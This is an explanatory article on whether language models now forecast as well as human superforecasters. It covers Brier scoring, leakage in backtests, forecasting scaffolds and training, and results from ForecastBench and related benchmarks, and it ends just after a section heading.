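# Strategic consequences of language models that forecast better than humans

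## How forecasts are scored and what "better than humans" means

Judgmental forecasting means assigning a probability to a single future event, such as an election result, a ceasefire or a change in interest rates, when no formula applied to past data can settle the question. Intelligence analysts, traders and hobbyists have long done this, and in the past few years researchers have had large language models do it too. The best models are now so close to human experts that the choice of accuracy measure can determine which ranks higher. A state or firm that forecasts better than its rivals might gain a lot in markets or in war, but any argument for such an advantage depends on measuring forecasting accuracy, which is difficult.

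Take one question. On 16 July 2026 the Bank of Korea was due to set its base rate, which stood at 2.50 percent. For their benchmark FABench, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight language models to forecast, as of 1 July, whether the bank would hold. Without search tools the models extended a long run of holds and put the chance of another at 0.60 to 0.83. With search they turned up the committee's split vote, the governor's guidance and accelerating inflation, and none went above 0.30. The bank raised the rate, so the question resolved "no". (Resolution is the recording of the true outcome under rules fixed beforehand.)

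### The Brier score

Most studies grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. In the Korean case, where the event did not happen, a forecast of 0.83 scored 0.69 and a forecast of 0.30 scored 0.09. A forecaster who knows nothing can score 0.25 on every question by always answering 0.5. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

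Two other scales are common enough to cause confusion. The original Brier score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) gives the best forecaster's score as 0.14, which is on the original scale and corresponds to roughly 0.07 on the modern one. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) proposed the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Unlike with Brier scores, higher is better, so a constant forecast of 0.5 earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100.

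How low can a score go? Suppose the true probability of an event is p and the forecaster reports r. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − r)². With probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is r². The expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term, p(1 − p), depends only on the event, so skill cannot reduce it. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and at most 0.25, for a coin toss. The second term, (r − p)², is the forecaster's error. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) illustrates the difference with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is one in six, but a forecaster who gives it still has an expected score of about 0.14.

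Everyone agrees on the probability that a fair die will land on six, but the "true" probability of a central bank's decision depends on what a forecaster could have known on the day, and nobody can look it up afterwards. One bad score could therefore reflect either poor judgment or bad luck. Scores on hundreds of questions can help distinguish the two, provided the questions do not all depend on the same few events.

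The identity also shows why researchers use the square. The second term is smallest when r = p, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what it believes. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules. If a forecaster believes an event has a 0.7 chance and reports 0.7, its expected score is 0.21. Reporting 0.9 instead adds 0.04, which brings the expected score to 0.25, the same as for reporting 0.5.

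Absolute error, the unsquared distance, lacks this property. Its expected value is p + r(1 − 2p), a straight line in r, so reporting 0 or 1 is always optimal, however unsure the forecaster is. Kučinskas and his co-authors first announced their index as strictly proper, then withdrew the claim when readers pointed out that for a single question it reduces to absolute error. With about ten independent questions, the distortion is already very small.

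A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first, which is what a contest rewards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system asked in September 2024 to forecast American politics and economics for 2025. An honest system would average over both possible election winners. A system that gambled would assume one winner and answer every question accordingly, and about half the time it would beat every honest rival. The paper quotes the winner of a 2022 contest who admitted to structuring his answers this way. The system at the top of a long leaderboard has probably had some luck of this kind, whether or not anybody intended it.

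Probabilities can be taken at face value only if the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the events to which it gives a 70 percent probability happen. A good Brier score does not guarantee calibration, which matters to anyone who weighs a probability against possible losses. Forecasters with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 had nearly equal accuracy, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.058 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.110 for Claude Opus 5.5.

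However, calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Paleka and his co-authors illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea who will win. Another gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom becomes pope, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the cardinals given a 10 percent chance won, rather than one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the second forecaster ahead, but only narrowly, at 0.0085 to 0.0099.

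### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A forecaster who always reports the base rate b for a class of events has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0475 for events that happen one time in twenty. So a score of 0.10 can be very good on one set of questions and poor on another.

Even within one question set, the average score can mislead. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 rare-event questions, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 0.5 on the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher, which is the wrong order for someone who worries mostly about rare disasters.

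Forecasters are hard to compare fairly because they don't all answer the same questions. New models arrive every few months, old questions expire, and expert panels are expensive to reconvene. One remedy is to estimate how hard each question was and subtract that difficulty from the forecaster's score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how the benchmark ForecastBench does this. Where a prediction market covers the question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code. If the price was 0.9 and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.01, so a forecast of 0.8, which scores 0.04, is 0.03 worse than the market. If the price had been 0.3, the difficulty would be 0.49, and a forecast of 0.4, which scores 0.36, would be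 0.13 better than the market.

Questions without a market need a statistical estimate. The benchmark treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, and estimates all the effects together using the overlap in the questions forecasters answered. The reliability of the results depends on that overlap. Bastani and colleagues point out that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the experts who took part in July 2024, so their relative standing depends entirely on a chain of models in between. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same objection. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells expert forecasts.

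The other remedy is to score forecasters against each other on questions they share. The platform Metaculus does this with peer scores, which compare the logarithms of the probabilities that two sides gave to what happened (the logarithmic score is also proper). If one side said 0.8 and the other 0.7, the first gains about 13 points if the event happens and loses about 41 if it does not. Difficulty largely cancels because both sides faced the same question. But the score depends on the opponents, so a zero against a strong field takes more skill than a zero against a weak one.

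### Leakage

All of this assumes that the forecaster does not already know the answer. A language model's training text can include news of anything that happened before its training cutoff, so a fair question must resolve after that date.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a given date does not work. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use no information from after the start of 2023. The instruction closed only 48 percent of the performance gap between questions whose outcomes the models could have learned in training and questions whose outcomes they could not. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of later knowledge in about 98 percent of cases, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. Question difficulty does not seem to explain the gap. On questions from the last quarter of 2024,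 GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, trained on later text, did better with 0.136. The two were about level on questions whose outcomes neither could have seen.

The safest design is a live test, in which developers ask the model about future events, store its answers, and wait for the outcomes. This can take weeks or years, and the model may be obsolete by the end. Backtests are appealing because they give developers a score the same day. They use events that have already resolved and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. However, information about the outcome still reaches the model in several ways, a problem known as leakage.

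The choice of questions can reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher reuses the question in 2025 because it has resolved. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a question that resolved by 2025 can only have resolved "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one well-known test set and at least 10 percent in another had this kind of shortcut. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what did not.

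Search is probably the worst source of leaked information in tests on past questions. Developers usually restrict a search engine to pages dated before the forecast, and *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. For 71 percent of questions on Google and 81 percent on DuckDuckGo, at least one returned page contained major later information. For 41 and 55 percent, respectively, a page gave the answer outright. The leaks came from old pages that had since been updated, sidebars with newer headlines, and wrong date stamps. Pages could also leak information by omission, as when a model was asked whether there would be a US–Iran war by 2024 and the search returned a timeline running to 2025 that listed none. On 93 questions where Google had returned the answer, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.24 with clean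 pages and 0.11 with strongly leaking ones (lower is better). That difference is larger than any plausible gain in skill. Even a perfect date filter wouldn't stop leakage through the ranking, because today's engine ranks old pages using today's associations. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the pandemic brings up the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

Cutoff dates are approximate. Developers publish them as guidance for users, and later rounds of training can add newer material. Paleka and his co-authors suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the cutoff or, more strictly, counting from the model's release date.

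Human forecasts may also leak into the training data or search results. If a market on the question has been open for two years, for example, the model may have access to its prices and its traders' arguments. A model that copies them will match human performance without being able to forecast anything itself. This can happen in live tests too.

A common check for contamination compares a model's scores before and after its cutoff and treats a drop as a sign of memorised answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so that no model could have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still failed the check by scoring worse on the later questions than on the earlier ones. Models legitimately know more about the months close to their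 cutoff, which produces the same drop as memorisation. The paper proves that backtest scores alone cannot separate the two causes.

It also shows that even partial leakage can greatly inflate a forecaster's score. If leaked information moves a forecast halfway from what it would otherwise have been to the true outcome, the error halves and the squared error falls to a quarter, so half the leakage produces three quarters of the full inflation. Measuring leakage requires an outside reference, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff or a comparable model that cannot have seen the answers.

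Some backtests are still useful. With such references, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoff in five models that the naive check would have flagged, although they found one clear case elsewhere. Paleka and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no proof that the flaws they found inflated any published result. Restricting a backtest to an archive of pages captured before the forecast date nearly eliminates the search problem. But when a paper reports parity with top humans from a backtest with ordinary web search, it is sensible to wait for live results.

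### The human yardsticks

Whether a model forecasts "better than humans" depends on which humans it is compared with. The lowest benchmark in common use is the median forecast of a group of ordinary people. It is harder to beat than it sounds, because individual errors partly cancel, so the median is usually more accurate than most of the group's members.

The next comparison is with a single expert, often a superforecaster. The term comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict geopolitical events, and the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more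 than 500 questions. At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters superforecasters and grouped them into teams with one another.

Kokotajlo reports that roughly 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, whereas if their success had been luck, they should have fallen back towards the average. They were also unpaid and had other commitments, so their scores are a high standard but hardly the limit of what people can do. Metaculus hires a comparable group, its Pro Forecasters, for their track records.

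A team of experts is the highest bar. In the Good Judgment Project's randomised comparisons, teams were on average 23 percent more accurate than individuals, which appears to mean that their Brier scores were 23 percent lower. As of May 2026, Metaculus thought models might soon approach an individual Pro, though not the Pro team, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, its survey of its own research. In the strict sense, superhuman forecasting means being clearly more accurate than the best human forecasters, alone or in teams, on the same questions, which is a much higher standard than beating the public's median.

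The market price is hard to place on this ladder. In a prediction market, a "yes" share pays 100 cents if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 63 cents implies a probability of about 63 percent, and anyone who thinks that is too low can expect to profit by buying. The price pools what traders know, which may include inside information and now model outputs. In the IARPA years, markets beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20 percent and lost to teams of superforecasters by 15 to 30 percent. How much information a price pools also depends heavily on how many people trade. The Polymarket questions in FABench had a median lifetime volume of about $10,400, and a price formed on so little money may reflect the views of very few people.

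Apart from accuracy, models can also be better than humans by being cheaper, faster and able to answer more questions than a human panel would. The top entrants in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament for bots spent about $1.40 a question. ForecastBench gives models 500 questions every two weeks, while its superforecasters answered one fixed set in 2024. Some accuracy scores also reward speed. The IARPA tournaments averaged scores over days as well as questions, so forecasters who reacted first to news scored better, and Mellers and colleagues found that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of success. Metaculus's "spot" scores avoid this by comparing all forecasts at one moment.

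The distinction matters for any claim about advantage. An agency that can afford expert panels on fifty questions a year could use an equally skilled model to forecast thousands, but its forecasts on the original fifty would be no more accurate.

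## How a language model turns a question into a probability

A language model given only a question has to answer from its training data, which ends at a cutoff date. Developers therefore put the model inside a scaffold, a program that lets it search for news, makes it reason in steps and combines several of its answers. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 bot tournament and concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses frontier models.

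### One question, step by step

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed the "Gulf of America". Entrants in a Metaculus tournament that year had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the new name before 1 July. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) traces how a forecasting agent, a model that chooses its own searches, handled this question.

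The scaffold first gives the model the deadline and the resolution rule, because details of wording can decide the outcome. In a FABench question on whether Seattle would win the opening game of the 2026 American football season, an overtime win counts as "yes" and a tie as "no". In the WorldAtlas case, the model had to forecast what one website would do, not whether the new name would catch on.

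Next the model needs a starting estimate. Many prompts have it note how much time is left, state what will happen if nothing changes, and sketch one scenario that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no". The base rate for similar events is a good anchor when there is one, and many systems start from the market price if a prediction market covers the question. Cassi, one of the strongest systems on ForecastBench in April 2026, includes the crowd's estimate in its prompt. Murphy's agent had no such anchor for WorldAtlas and started at 0.50.

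The agent then searched, and after each step it updated a short record of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions, which helped it choose the next search. The first search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail, so the agent lowered its forecast to 0.05. It then found that Google Maps had already changed its label, and raised the forecast to 0.65. Several more searches were inconclusive. Near the end it learned that WorldAtlas uses static map images, reasoned that such sites take years to update, and submitted 0.28. The question resolved "no".

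In a backtest, the scaffold also has to filter out pages that postdate the forecast. Murphy combined date limits with a second model that checked each result, and an audit still found later information in 1.5 percent of the results that passed.

The model writes the final probability itself, and no formula connects that number to the evidence. Murphy tried using Bayes' rule to connect them. For each batch of search results, a model rated how typical the text would look if the answer were "yes" and if it were "no", and the rule converted these ratings into a new probability. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.7 on the Brier Index, where higher is better, while the probabilities the model wrote freely scored 70.4. Keeping the written record of evidence raised the scores of two Gemini models by two to three points on a larger set of questions but did not improve GPT-5.4's score.

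### Averaging several attempts

Murphy ran the WorldAtlas question five times. The other four attempts missed the point about static maps, and the average of all five was 0.57. That is a poor forecast for something that didn't happen, but it still beat the typical attempt. For forecasts p₁ to p_K with average p̄, and outcome y,

average of (pₖ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pₖ − p̄)².

The last term is the spread among the attempts, and averaging removes it. Here the attempts' Brier scores averaged about 0.36, while their average forecast scored 0.32. Averaging can't correct an error that most of the attempts share.

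The gain from combining runs persists on large question sets. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs ten independent search agents on each question. On 498 ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen agent scored 0.1182, the mean of ten scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138 (lower is better). The first five runs provide most of the benefit.

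When Alur and colleagues had another model read all ten arguments and pick a new probability, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. A different kind of supervisor scored 0.1125, better than the average. It lists the points on which the agents disagree, runs new searches to settle them, and replaces the average only when it has high confidence in the change. But Murphy found in preliminary tests that a similar supervisor did worse than the plain average, so the benefit may depend on the model or the search tools.

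### Adjusting the final number

The last step pushes the combined forecast away from 0.5. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 0.70 corresponds to odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.847. Multiplying this logarithm by 1.5 gives 1.271, which converts back to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.271) = 0.78. The same multiplier turns 0.30 into 0.22 and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

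An average of forecasts can be too cautious because each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.70. Their average is 0.70, but someone with both pieces would multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and forecast 0.84.

Ten runs of one model with one search engine share most of their evidence, so this argument applies less strongly to them than to a crowd of people. Models also hedge in individual forecasts. Alur and colleagues quote OpenAI's o3 on whether the swimmer César Cielo would keep his 50-metre freestyle world record for another month. The model put the chance of the record surviving any given week above 99 percent, then lowered its forecast for the month from 98 to 97 percent to allow for unknowns. The researchers suspect that this habit comes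 from training on human ratings of answers, and report that changing the prompt did little to reduce it.

Their system multiplies the log-odds by √3, about 1.73, a value they took from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test. This improved the score to 0.1076, compared with 0.1140 for the plain average. Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8.

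Sharpening worsens a forecast that is on the wrong side of 0.5. It would have moved the WorldAtlas average from 0.57 to 0.62. It also worsens forecasts that are already well calibrated. If the right probability is 0.70, reporting 0.78 adds about 0.007 to the expected Brier score. Murphy found no clear overall gain from recalibrating Gemini 3.1 Pro. A multiplier that suited o3 in 2025 may therefore be wrong for a newer model, so developers need to check it on resolved questions.

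### The AIA Forecaster against superforecasters

With all these parts, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.1076 in its main backtest. On the same 498 questions, the median superforecaster answer scored 0.1110, o3 alone 0.1221, and the public's median answer 0.1451. The system and the superforecasters tied, since the difference between their scores is well within chance (p = 0.15). Sharpening can help people too, so Alur and colleagues also applied it to the superforecasters' answers. The system stayed slightly ahead even with the multiplier that gave the superforecasters their best score.

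The system searched the live web when forecasting past events, so its search results could leak information from after the forecast date. Alur and colleagues had a model flag suspicious results, checked a sample by hand, and estimated that 1.65 percent of results contained later information. Removing everything flagged changed the score of a simpler version of the system from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flagged results gave 0.1166. Those changes are much smaller than the gap of 0.0034 between the system and the superforecasters. However, the flagging model missed 9 of the 25 real leaks in the hand-checked sample. The low leakage rate also doesn't carry over to other models. With gpt-oss-120b in place of o3, 17 percent of searches leaked, affecting 57 percent of the questions in another test set.

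A live test avoids the problem. Over seven nights in August 2025, the system forecast open markets without seeing their prices, and 64 of those markets had closed by 26 August. It scored 0.100 on them, against 0.111 for the market price, a difference too small to mean much with 64 questions. Without search it scored 0.361, far worse than if it had forecast 0.5 on every question. The test is good evidence that search matters on fast-moving questions, but it included no superforecasters, so it cannot confirm the system's tie with them.

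The system did less well on harder questions. On 1,610 forecasts from 322 actively traded markets, it scored 0.126 and the market scored 0.111, where lower is better. A blend with about two thirds of the weight on the market scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price did not reflect.

### What search adds: FABench

FABench allows a closer look at search because it gives every model the same questions and tools. Wang and colleagues posed 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, in nine domains from finance to weather. Language models wrote 254 of them from calendars and news, and the other 33 came from Polymarket. For recurring releases such as inflation figures or company earnings, a fixed rule determined each threshold from earlier values, so the outcome could not influence it. Outcomes could have influenced some of the other questions, because the models that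 wrote them could see the outcomes.

Half of each list of search results comes from old versions of Wikipedia articles and an archive of 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, which cannot contain later information. The other half comes from live web search. A separate model screens each of these pages without being given the question or the answer. It removes sidebars and recommended headlines, then judges whether the remaining text was public before 1 July. If the timing is still unclear, the scaffold withholds the page. In the runs that used only web search, this screening excluded 16 percent of about 300,000 pages. A more careful second review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had wrongly passed.

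Each of the eight models answered with and without these tools. The scores below are on the Brier Index, where always answering 0.5 scores 50.

| Model | No search | With search | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
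| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

Search helped all eight models, and those that read more pages tended to gain more. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first without tools but fourth with search, when it read less than one page per question. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain, so leaked outcomes cannot explain most of it. The scores are still modest. About 62 percent of the questions resolved "yes", and someone who knew only that and answered 0.62 every time would have scored 51.5. The best model's squared error was 31 percent lower than that of answering 0.5 every time.

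Search does not always help. In an earlier run, with 232 questions posed as of 1 March and a smaller search budget, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly worse with search than without it. In the July set, the gains from search were largest in technology and culture, but accuracy in geopolitics fell slightly on average, perhaps because the coverage was mostly commentary and competing predictions.

On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, every model did worse than the market without search. With search, six of the eight scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, though many of these markets were thinly traded. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included only markets with regular trading, and all 12 models it tested did worse than the market price. It uses the original Brier scale, extended to questions with several answers, so its scores run higher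 than the earlier ones. The best model scored 0.546, the market 0.498, and equal probabilities for every answer 0.771. Traders may have had information that the news archive lacked, so the gap between the models and the market does not measure reasoning alone.

*Forecast-Dojo* replays each event at several dates, which shows how models use news as it arrives. With search, the average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third, but it barely changed without search. The improvement was greatest when a lot of new evidence had appeared, and it correlated more closely with how much of that evidence a model wrote down than with how many searches it made.

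Models can go wrong after finding the right pages, and Wang and colleagues traced some of these failures on FABench. Averaged over the models, forecasts on 41 questions were worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 without search but better with it, while the reverse was true on 11. On 76 questions, forecasts were worse than 0.5 both with and without search.

Models were asked whether India would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan mission by 15 September. The programme's head had recently pointed to the end of the year or later, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 gave more weight to an older rumour on social media that named a specific launch window. With web search alone, four models gave a probability of 0.50 or higher, and no launch took place by the deadline.

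In another case, the published consensus was itself wrong. Models gave a probability of 0.72 to 0.99 that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Most industry forecasts were also above that figure, and the models treated the few lower ones as unlikely extremes. The film took $43.1 million.

The third error was to apply a true fact to the wrong case. When asked whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, models found the production timeline for a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. More searching might have fixed this error, but it would not have helped with *Moana*, where nearly every source supported the same answer.

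### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning on outcomes, they take a question that has resolved since the training cutoff, have the model forecast it several times, and score each forecast. They then adjust the model to make the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely. Suppose the event happened and four attempts gave 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01, 0.09, 0.16 and 0.36, with an average of 0.155. Training reinforces the two attempts that scored below the average and discourages the other two, the last one most strongly.

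But perhaps 0.6 was the right forecast and the forecast of 0.9 was lucky. Over enough questions the luck should cancel, though it makes learning slow and erratic. Levy reproduced the problem in school arithmetic by replacing each correct answer, say 70, with a random "yes" or "no" that came up "yes" 70 percent of the time. In one run the model learned nearly as well as it did from the true answers, and in another it learned little more than the answer format. Levy therefore trained on Polymarket prices instead of outcomes, and the forecasts of a model with only 1.5 billion parameters ended up closer to those prices than Claude Sonnet 3.5's were. This shows that the model learned to imitate the market, but not that it learned to forecast better than the market.

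*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) dealt with the noise by using many more questions and avoiding yes-or-no ones, which bad reasoning gets right half the time. One model turned about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and another discarded or rewrote the bad ones. This left about 52,000 questions, 7 percent of those generated. Over 40 percent of the questions selected at one stage contained their own answer, and training without the clean-up made the model worse.

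The model had to give an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. A Brier-style reward gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest at q = p, where it equals p². So on a hard question, where the best guess has a 10 percent chance of being right, the expected reward is at most 0.01. A model trained on this reward stopped guessing on such questions and answered "Unknown" about 40 percent of the time. Chandak and colleagues added one point for every correct answer, which raises the expected reward in this example to 0.11. Reporting q = p still maximizes the expected reward. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4 percent.

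On 302 later questions from news outlets absent from the training data, their 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, which is about 15 times its size. It was more accurate than one much larger model but less accurate than others. It also improved on Metaculus questions but stayed behind a few larger models.

Ye and colleagues tried a simpler method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a smaller model learns to copy the recorded searches and reasoning of a larger one. On 230 later events, the smaller model's score (lower is better) fell from 0.924 to 0.749, and its top answer was right 43 percent of the time, up from 35 percent. But the model was very weak before training, and 0.749 is only a little better than the 0.771 it would score by giving every answer the same probability. The trained model also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4, so it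 may have learned mainly to look things up more often.

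## How models have scored against human forecasters

The AIA Forecaster tied with superforecasters in a backtest, but live contests give better evidence. Three have run long enough to show a trend: the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, and Metaculus's FutureEval and Metaculus Cup. In all three, models were well behind the best humans until the first half of 2025 and had roughly caught up by the summer of 2026.

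### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses two kinds of question in equal numbers. A program writes the "dataset" questions by filling in templates from regularly updated sources such as economic statistics, share prices, Wikipedia and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. One from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the previous year. The "market" questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from the same round was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 casualties among uniformed personnel by the end of that month.

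The benchmark scores market questions and dataset questions separately, then averages the results. The institute thinks market questions are in some ways the better test of judgment, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and base rates, which suits a machine.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with 39 superforecasters and with members of the public. In July 2024, both human groups answered the same 200 questions, sampled from the models' set of 1,000. The superforecasters' median forecasts were more accurate than the best model's (p < 0.001). Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the public's median, even with news search and the crowd's forecasts on the market questions.

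By October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score (lower is better) of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

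The institute opened the leaderboard to outside teams that month, and two of them soon did better than any model the institute had run itself. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that entries from xAI and Cassi had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts, while Cassi built a long pipeline of sub-questions, searches and several models.

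In early July 2026, the blogger Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI had reached the top level of forecasting, based partly on what startup founders had told him about their trading profits. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Its test of equal accuracy gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14.

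None of these p-values is small enough to establish a difference, but they do not establish equality either, because noisy data can hide a real difference. The institute wrote that the results fitted parity better than a lead for the models. On market questions alone, Cassi became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters.

Superforecasters and the best AI forecasters remained about level into the autumn. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters and 68.8 for the best specialised AI on the Brier Index, where higher is better. The public scored 62.8, and models without special tuning scored a little over 61. In Brier scores, where lower is better, superforecasters are at about 0.0967, the best specialised AI at about 0.0973, and the public at 0.138.

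The drop in superforecasters' scores since October 2025 does not mean that they have got worse. After subtracting each question's difficulty, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of the current pool, so every published score drops when the pool gets harder. *The copier line* points out that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Gaps between forecasters on the same date are more informative. In April the best AI entry was 4.5 points behind the superforecasters on market questions, and in August a newer entry from Cassi was one point ahead.

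### The frozen human baseline

Eight days after the institute claimed parity, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that systems which improve every few months are being compared with one set of human answers from 2024. It also argued that the conditions held those forecasters back, because they worked largely alone, under time pressure, and did little updating. About eight people answered each question, whereas a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16, who can also revise their forecasts as news comes in. In an earlier post, Good Judgment said that developers have since had time to study the dataset templates, which were new to the superforecasters.

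Much of this is fair. The panel's score is also less well supported than it seems, because only 57 of its market questions had resolved by August 2026, and together they count as much as its 521 dataset questions.

The benchmark adjusts scores for question difficulty, and this seems to work on market questions. *The copier line* checked whether the superforecaster panel had faced an unusually favourable mix of questions. Correcting for the mix improved the panel's score by only 0.0006, so the mix does not explain its result.

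But no adjustment can show how the same people would do today, partly because they would have much better tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. The adjustment also can't account for teamwork, since ForecastBench has only the median forecast of people working separately.

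The institute conceded in July that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time, and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Harford wrote that it was still gathering the new forecasts, and it does not appear to have published any results by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July post. Good Judgment expects little from the new round if it repeats the old design. The round would at least test current systems and current superforecasters on the same questions, which ForecastBench has not done for any of the current top systems.

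### Copying the market price

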